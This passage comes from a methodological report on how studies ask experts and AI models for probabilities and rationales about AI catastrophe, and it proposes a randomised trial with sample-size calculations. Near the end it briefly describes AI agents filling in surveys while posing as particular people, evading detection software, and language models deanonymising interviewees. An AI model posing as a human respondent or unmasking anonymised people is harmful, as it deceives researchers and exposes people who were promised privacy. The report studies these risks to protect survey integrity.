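That is more than seven times what the expert believes. But the equal split would need a weight of about one half to reach 10%, which seems too much to attribute to the layout.

A weaker pull toward the equal split could still help explain why experts gave surprisingly similar estimates for risks as different as toxic content and AI-designed weapons. When they assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimates for all 24 risks were between about 5% and 12%. An expert who believes the probability is 0.3% would report 5% if they gave the equal split a weight of 24%. The loose definition of catastrophe could also explain the similarity, since it included "global breakdown of truth and trust", and people can disagree about whether that has happened.

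Reporting a mean instead of a median can change an estimate more than the layout can, because a few very high answers can pull a mean far upwards, as one expert's did in Livermore's earthquake study. Saeri and colleagues report means, and say their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. LEAP and AIRO report medians.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates for their 24 categories of AI risk as if the risks were independent, because they did not ask about the combination and the risks are probably correlated. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The categories also overlap, so an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

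Each expert estimated only the risks they claimed to know about, which left between 34 and 163 people per risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. In a separate question, all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in that question but twentieth when the specialists rated its severity. The two questions differed in both format and respondents, so either could explain the difference in rank.

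### Assumptions about AI progress

LEAP's experts also gave forecasts for two imagined futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
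| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the experts' estimate rises more than twelvefold, from less than one in a thousand to one in a hundred, and a newspaper could truthfully report either figure.

Optimists and pessimists both expected rapid progress to be more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Readers could find this disagreement in the rationales but not in the final probabilities, just as Carlsmith's premises had made it possible to see where his reviewers disagreed.

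AIRO's models gave a median probability of catastrophe by 2050 three times as high as that of LEAP's experts. This difference can't be attributed to the models' rationales, because the models are different forecasters and answered three months later, after reading whatever news they found. Estimates also varied among the models. Opus 5 gave 1.5% by 2050 and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, though both had to explain their estimates.

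In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. This is a reason to take the models' judgment seriously on questions whose outcomes become known. It is as uncertain for models as for people whether that skill extends to forecasting a catastrophe by 2050.

### Larger effects than argument has had

The next table compares several of these differences by dividing the higher odds by the lower. The last two rows show how much the eight-week debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI changed each side's estimates, which is the closest available measure of how reasons affect estimates of this risk.

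| What differed | Estimates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the disaster (LEAP, by 2050) | 2% and 62% | 80 |
| Assumed AI progress (LEAP, by 2030) | 0.08% and 1% | 13 |
| Deadline (LEAP, 2030 or 2050) | 0.3% and 2% | 6.8 |
| AI model (AIRO, by 2050) | 1.5% and 7.5% | 5.3 |
| Precautions (Delphi, dangerous capabilities) | 21.5% and 12% | 2.0 |
| Eight weeks of argument, concerned group | 25% and 20% | 1.3 |
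| Eight weeks of argument, sceptics | 0.10% and 0.12% | 1.2 |

A disaster that kills 50 people is more likely than one that kills 800 million, so experts should give it a higher probability. Most of the large ratios are therefore not signs of bias. But someone comparing two headlines about "AI catastrophe" could mistake a difference in definitions for a disagreement about AI. If one survey required rationales and another didn't, even a small difference in their definitions could outweigh the effect of the rationales.

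Effects of presentation alone, with the question unchanged, are harder to find in these studies because nobody randomly assigned experts to different formats. Plous's surveys on nuclear war are better evidence of such effects, since mentioning a number beforehand shifted people's estimates.

### Fifty estimates and fifty rationales

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, went much further in demanding reasons. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and asked human experts to estimate the risk from one of them, a ransomware attack on a small company. The researchers split this risk into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

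To see how these quantities would change as AI improved, the researchers set five levels of AI ability, each defined by a task from a hacking test. At each level, the experts imagined criminals using an AI system that could do nothing harder than that task, and estimated all ten quantities. Each of the 50 estimates needed a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, a level of confidence that the truth lay between them, and a rationale. Each round therefore required 200 numbers and 50 rationales. Between the two rounds, superforecasters questioned the experts about their reasons in an online workshop.

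Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), estimates that a single attack model takes up to a month of part-time work. To reduce the work, the researchers left out any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. They had AI models play cybersecurity experts to produce estimates for all nine attacks, because nine human panels would have been very expensive.

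Some experts gave strange answers even though they had to write rationales. One expert, asked how much AI would raise a quantity, gave a figure three times lower than the starting value without AI. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. Experts might reasonably have reported more uncertainty when their estimates were far from the group's average. Some did, but for at least one expert the two were almost unrelated (the correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts). Murray and colleagues did not run a panel without rationales, so we can't tell whether requiring them made these oddities less common.

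The researchers tested whether a reader could catch bad estimates. Before sending 12 probabilities to a cybersecurity expert for review, they falsified three and wrote false rationales to match. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, since a fluent rationale might have led the reviewer to accept a wrong number. But the test had only one reviewer, and cybersecurity, unlike rare catastrophes, has plenty of past cases to compare estimates against.

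The method also becomes harder to trust as the event becomes rarer. Murray and colleagues note that narrow steps are easier to estimate, but that experts may each picture a different way of completing a step, so the combined estimate may not match an attack any of them had in mind. For simplicity, the calculation assigns no probability to routes the researchers did not think of, a gap Carlsmith also recognised in his own chain of premises. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about average outcomes, so the method probably understates the total risk when a few extreme attacks cause most of the damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those attacks separately.

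## How should an AI risk study ask for reasons and test their effect?

To test whether giving reasons changes experts' estimates, a study should collect a private probability from each expert, randomly assign the experts to different requests for reasons, and then ask for the probability again. No one appears to have done this with experts on a rare catastrophe. A simple version would need to start with about 220 experts, and it could still fail if too many drop out or let an AI system write their reasons.

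### What to ask, and in what order

Experts should give their first number before they write anything or see anyone else's answer. Otherwise a researcher can't tell experts who changed their minds from experts who thought differently all along. In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues also recommend collecting independent judgments and rationales before a team starts talking. But people may stick to their first number once they have given it.

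A study should ask experts for reasons both for and against expecting a catastrophe, because asking for only one side can push their estimates in that direction. Two or three reasons on each side are enough, since people who struggle to list ten may conclude that there are few. But asking for both sides doubles the writing, and an expert who thinks a catastrophe is nearly impossible may just invent a reason to expect one.

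Researchers should ask about the routes to a catastrophe and the steps within each route in separate exercises, because listing routes tends to raise estimates and multiplying the probabilities of steps tends to lower them. They should check both results against the expert's direct estimate. Suppose an expert gives 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1% to three ways AI could kill a tenth of humanity, but only 0.2% to the catastrophe as a whole. The total can't be smaller than the first route alone, so at least one estimate has to change. The researcher should let the expert decide what to revise, since the mistake could be in the parts or in the total.

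Detailed breakdowns take a lot of experts' time, so a study can afford only a few steps. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way of choosing them, in which experts build a simplified network of questions whose answers should change the final estimate. Karger and colleagues had proposed scoring each question by roughly this ratio:

(difference between the average estimates after "yes" and after "no") / (typical spread of estimates after each answer).

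If experts average 8% after a "yes" and 2% after a "no", with a standard deviation of 3 points each time, the ratio is 2. For a question unrelated to AI risk, such as whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, the ratio would be about zero. For AI risk it would be better to calculate the ratio in log-odds, because the experts with the highest estimates would largely determine a ratio calculated in percentage points.

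Experts should read one another's reasons, with names removed, before any open discussion and before they see the group's average. In Srinivasan and colleagues' model, reading reasons helps because it lets readers count shared evidence only once. The drawbacks are more reading, the chance that a persuasive mistake will spread, and the risk that readers will recognise the writer.

Finally, the study should publish both the first and final estimates. Readers could then see how much the exercise changed experts' estimates, and distinguish changes of mind from the effect of experts dropping out. Some experts may hesitate to revise if the change will be public, so the published data should leave out names. The form should leave the second answer blank, because pre-filling it with the first makes it easy to change nothing.

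### A trial with five groups

Researchers have already run randomised trials of other ways of asking for forecasts. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, Dellavigna, Otis and Vivalt randomly varied the units, the examples, and whether people typed a number or moved a slider, but not whether they gave reasons. Most of these changes made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when the slider covered a wider range. For small probabilities, the slider result favours letting experts type "1 in" followed by any number.

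In the proposed trial, every expert practises estimating small probabilities and then privately estimates the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two weeks later, each expert does one of five tasks and estimates the chance again.

| Group | Task before the second estimate | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | Write about an unrelated subject for a similar time | – |
| Free rationale | Explain the estimate | Number only |
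| Both sides | Give two reasons to expect the catastrophe and two reasons not to | Number only |
| Decomposition | Estimate routes (half the group) or steps (the other half) | Number only |
| Exchange | Explain the estimate, then read six other experts' reasons without names or numbers | Free rationale |

The number-only group shows how much estimates change when people simply answer again. Its unrelated writing task keeps the workload similar, so a difference between groups is less likely to come from tiredness. In the exchange group, each expert should read a random selection of reasons that the free-rationale group wrote earlier. If members read one another's reasons instead, one eloquent person could sway many of them, and their answers would no longer be independent evidence.

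The main outcome is the average shift in log-odds. An estimate of zero would make it infinite, so the researchers have to choose a replacement value in advance. If even two experts in a group of 47 answer zero, replacing those answers with 1 in a billion instead of 1 in a million lowers the geometric mean of the group's odds by about a quarter.

The researchers should also compare how much estimates vary within each group, how often experts contradict themselves, and how many drop out. To measure accuracy, they could add 30 questions that resolve within a year, some about unlikely events, and have each group answer them using its assigned method. Better scores would be encouraging, but would not prove that a method works for forecasts about 2050.

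The study could also use the short-term questions to test whether the reasons help readers. Karger and colleagues suggest scoring a rationale by how much it improves its readers' Brier scores. If a reader raises their forecast from 10% to 30% and the event happens, the rationale scores 0.81 − 0.49 = 0.32. If the event doesn't happen, it scores 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08.

### How many experts would it take?

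Suppose the researchers want to detect a doubling of the odds, which is a shift of ln 2, or 0.693, in log-odds. Suppose also that experts' log-odds have a standard deviation of 2. If the typical answer is 1%, about two-thirds of experts then answer between 0.14% and 7%. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the standard formula for the number of people in each group:

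n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the shift to detect. For a test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift that is really there, z₂ is 0.84. The answer is

2 × 4 × 2.80² / 0.693² ≈ 131.

Most of that number comes from disagreements that existed before the trial. If the researchers adjust for each expert's first estimate, they can multiply n by (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between first and second estimates.

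| Correlation | Experts per group | Experts in five groups |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 131 | 655 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 490 |
| 0.8 | 47 | 235 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 125 |

A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic by the standards of medical trials. Walters and colleagues examined 464 correlations between patients' answers before and after the start of 20 trials and found an average of 0.50. The correlation could be higher for experts, because their views of AI may hardly change in two weeks, whereas patients' health can change over months. Researchers could measure the correlation in a small pilot before settling on a sample size.

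Having 47 people per group is also enough for only one comparison, and the table above lists four. With the usual correction for four tests, the trial needs about 67 per group, or 335 people who finish. If 21% leave, as in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, it must start with about 425. Few AI risk studies could recruit that many specialists. A trial with only the number-only, both-sides and exchange groups would need to start with about 220, which is feasible. In that design, the exchange group should write reasons on both sides before reading, so that comparing it with the both-sides group isolates the effect of reading.

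Even that trial could miss effects that matter. Koriat and colleagues' volunteers showed a 5% shrinkage in log-odds after giving a contrary reason. Detecting a similar shrinkage among experts who start at 0.1% would take about 190 people per group, even with a correlation of 0.8. Changes in spread are also harder to detect. With 47 people per group and only the final answers to compare, the standard deviation would have to fall from 2 to about 1.3 for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

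### When the first number anchors the second

Asking for a first estimate lets the trial use fewer experts, but it could also hide the effect of requiring rationales. An expert who wrote 0.1% two weeks ago may write 0.1% again to seem consistent, or because they start from that number. Every group gives a first estimate, so this anchoring is more likely to hide a difference between groups than to create one.

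Anchoring also makes the required sample look smaller than it is. If experts stick to their first answers, the correlation might rise from 0.8 to 0.9, which by itself would cut the requirement from 47 people per group to 25. But if anchoring also halves the shift in log-odds, the requirement quadruples to about 99.

A longer gap between estimates should weaken the anchor, but it would probably also lower the correlation between them. The study could instead ask some experts at the start about a different catastrophe, such as nuclear war, and adjust for that answer. It would correlate less with their final AI estimate, but they would have no earlier AI estimate to defend. Comparing their final estimates with those of experts who gave an initial AI estimate would show how strong the anchor was. Without any adjustment, detecting a twofold difference would again take 131 people in each group.

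### People who would rather not write

People skip questions that ask for writing more often than multiple-choice questions. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* reports that between 3% and just over 50% of its US panel skip an open-ended question, depending on the question. Experts who volunteer for an AI risk study may be more patient than these panelists, but they are also busier.

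An expert who thinks AI catastrophe is absurd may see little point in writing two reasons to expect one, and may drop out. If the fifth of a group with the lowest estimates drop out, and estimates have the spread assumed above, the group's average odds will about double without anyone changing their mind. Dropout alone would then produce the effect the trial was meant to detect.

Dropout is another reason to collect first estimates before telling experts which task they will get. Researchers can then check whether those who left had given unusual estimates. Experts who refuse to write should still be able to give a second estimate, and the analysis should keep them in their assigned group. Keeping them may make the effect of writing look smaller, but it avoids mistaking a change in who responded for a change in what experts think.

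### Rationales written by AI

An expert who submits a chatbot's answer has not done the task. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in mid-2025 and recorded when people copied the questions and pasted in text. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk of using AI to write answers. None of the Prolific participants admitted it when asked.

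Professionals may do this too. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) examined software professionals' suspiciously similar accounts of their own work, and warned that generated text can make people's experiences look more consistent than they are. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI answers were longer and mentioned more themes than other answers, but were more alike. A panel that relied on chatbots could therefore produce impressive rationales and appear to agree on the reasons.

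Participants' use of AI would also weaken the trial. If a fifth of a group let a chatbot write their reasons and were unaffected by the task, the average shift would fall by a fifth, and the trial would need about 74 people per group instead of 47. If they read the chatbot's answer and adopted its view, the trial would measure the effect of AI advice instead.

Detection software does not reliably catch AI-written answers. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested detectors on three real surveys, including one of PhD students. The best detectors could usually recognise answers that a model wrote from the question alone. They did little better than chance when an AI agent imitated a particular person throughout the survey. Looking for patterns across a person's answers, such as unusually uniform lengths, worked better. But at a setting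 that wrongly flagged 5% of humans, this method caught only 28% of the agents. In a panel of 300 that included 30 such agents, it would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag about 14 people.

Blocking paste does not reliably prevent AI use either. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. On Prolific, AI use fell from 8% to zero after people were asked not to use it, though with 50 people in each group this could have been chance. The request also stopped some AI agents. In February 2026, when the survey instructions requested answers without AI help, Anthropic's Claude agent refused to complete the survey in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's agent completed it in 7 of 30.

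A study of experts should therefore ask them to write their reasons without AI, tell them why it is asking, and record when they paste text, with their consent. It could also let them dictate their reasons, which makes using AI much less tempting.

### Reasons invented after the number

Experts are more likely to write a defence of their number if the study collects it first. Such a defence can omit what really moved the estimate, as it did when the estate agents left out the listing price. The trial can test this by asking the number-only group for its reasons after the second estimate. If that group's reasons and numbers both look the same as the free-rationale group's, writing probably recorded opinions without changing them.

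Researchers can also check whether a rationale fits the estimate it accompanies. They could show the rationale to another expert without the estimate and ask that expert to guess the probability the writer gave. If readers can't tell rationales for 0.1% from rationales for 10%, the rationales leave out whatever made the estimates differ.

Readers' grades alone would be a poor way to judge the rationales. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score tens of thousands of rationales from the Good Judgment tournament for 60 patterns, such as extreme confidence or a mismatch between the forecast and the reasons. On 5,190 rationales that other forecasters had also rated, the model's combined score had a correlation of 0.23 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, compared with 0.07 for the human ratings. The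 human raters favored longer rationales, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy, and largely overlooked extreme confidence, which was associated with worse forecasts.

The model's scores were more useful for identifying bad forecasts than for identifying the best ones. They could help researchers decide which rationales to question. But tournament forecasters could choose whether to write a rationale, so the correlations don't show that writing one made anyone more accurate. The correlations also don't show that the same patterns indicate a good estimate of an unprecedented event.

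### Fear of being identified

Experts may write less frankly if they think readers will recognise them, and they have good reason to worry. In 2025, Anthropic published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) selected 24 interviews that mentioned a publication and used AI with web search to find the publication for six of them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) then judged that they had correctly identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same set and made two wrong matches. Nobody could confirm the matches with certainty.

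Removing names from rationales is weak protection against identifying the experts who wrote them. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested AI systems on 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages, so the correct identities were known. The best systems identified nearly half. In a sample of the interviews that AI could identify, at least one system could still identify 85% after names and similar details were masked. AI risk experts may be even easier to identify, since many have published the arguments they would put in a rationale.

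These studies measure the risk of exposure, but not whether fear of exposure changes what experts write or estimate. A cautious study would publish each person's first and final estimates in one file and paraphrased reasons in another, with nothing linking the two. Outside researchers who need to check how the reasons relate to the estimates could see the original responses under a confidentiality agreement. Ordinary readers, however, could no longer see which reasons led to which estimate.

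### Is one probability the wrong thing to ask for?

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that a single probability hides how little experts know. He gives the example of a die with one starred face, two blank faces and three hidden faces. Only one face in six is known to have a star, so the "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two measures ignorance, which a single estimate of 1/3, based on the visible faces, would not show.

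For AI risk, Lohn proposes three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). The corresponding probability is C / (C + N). An expert who has weighed complete evidence (C = 0.25, N = 0.75, I = 0) and one who knows almost nothing (C = 0.001, N = 0.003, I = 0.996) would both report 25%.

By the same arithmetic, the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 debate could have had the same belief in catastrophe.

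| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of none | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

They would then disagree only about the evidence for safety. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, but thinks their stated arguments suggest that their beliefs differ as well. Nobody asked them the questions needed to find out.

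The three numbers also have problems. When ignorance is high, the probability depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers. If the second expert lowered C from 0.001 to 0.0001, the probability would fall from 25% to about 3%, and hardly anyone could say which value better described their evidence. Combining experts' numbers is also awkward. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, their combined belief is 32% if the remainder is ignorance, but about 4% under one common rule if the remainder is certainty that nothing will happen. Lohn acknowledges that such rules can give strange results and that experts are more practiced with probabilities.

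Forecasters reply that even rough single probabilities are useful. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in an interview that recording forecasts of existential risk lets people see how beliefs about the risks, and about which policies would help, change over time. Probabilities also help people choose between policies. Karger and colleagues point out that halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 does more good than halving one of 1 in 100,000, and a government can't make that comparison if it knows only that both risks are plausible. Researchers can also score probabilities on short-term questions with well-understood rules once the outcomes are known.

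Lohn would still ask for probabilities, so the two sides are closer than this suggests. He would add two questions, one about the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and one about the evidence against it. He notes that the researchers who ran the 2023 debate have since said that alternatives like his deserve more weight. In the trial, Lohn's questions should come after the final probability. They ask participants to consider both sides, so asking them earlier would give the number-only group part of the treatment.

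### Do decision-makers want the number or the reasons?

*The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* (2024) argues that forecasters' facts, reasons and models are often worth more than their final numbers. It cites a paper in the journal Intelligence and National Security which concluded that the most fundamental obstacle was that decision-makers weren't interested in probability estimates. The essay attributes the shortage of good rationales to tournaments, where competitors who face 30 to 50 questions do best by spending a little time on each, so nobody studies one question deeply. The essay's author has a commercial interest in this conclusion, having co-founded FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts with reasons attached.

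The essay also says that the two sides in the 2023 debate would probably have agreed more if they had used explicit models such as Carlsmith's. But Carlsmith's reviewers all read his model and still disagreed enormously.

A commenter on the essay defended giving numbers without rationales. The commenter argued that rationales take a lot of work, and that people use weather forecasts without reading the meteorology because forecasters have a good record. Even when forecasters have no record, readers can use their numbers to spot large changes in opinion and decide where reasons are worth discussing. The commenter also suspected that some officials ask for reasons because they don't trust the forecast, in which case a rationale written by AI might make them trust it less.

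The comparison with weather is weakest for rare catastrophes, because nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. Officials who can't judge experts by their results have more need to examine the experts' reasons, but they may also be impressed by long rationales, as the tournament's raters were.

Researchers could measure how officials use reasons instead of relying on what officials ask for. Karger and colleagues propose randomised trials in which policymakers see either carefully chosen trees of questions or miscellaneous forecasts, to see which changes their views faster. A similar trial could take one forecast of AI risk, show officials the number, the reasons or both, and ask them to divide a budget between precautions. Including some rationales with deliberate mistakes would show whether officials check the argument or are just reassured that there is one.
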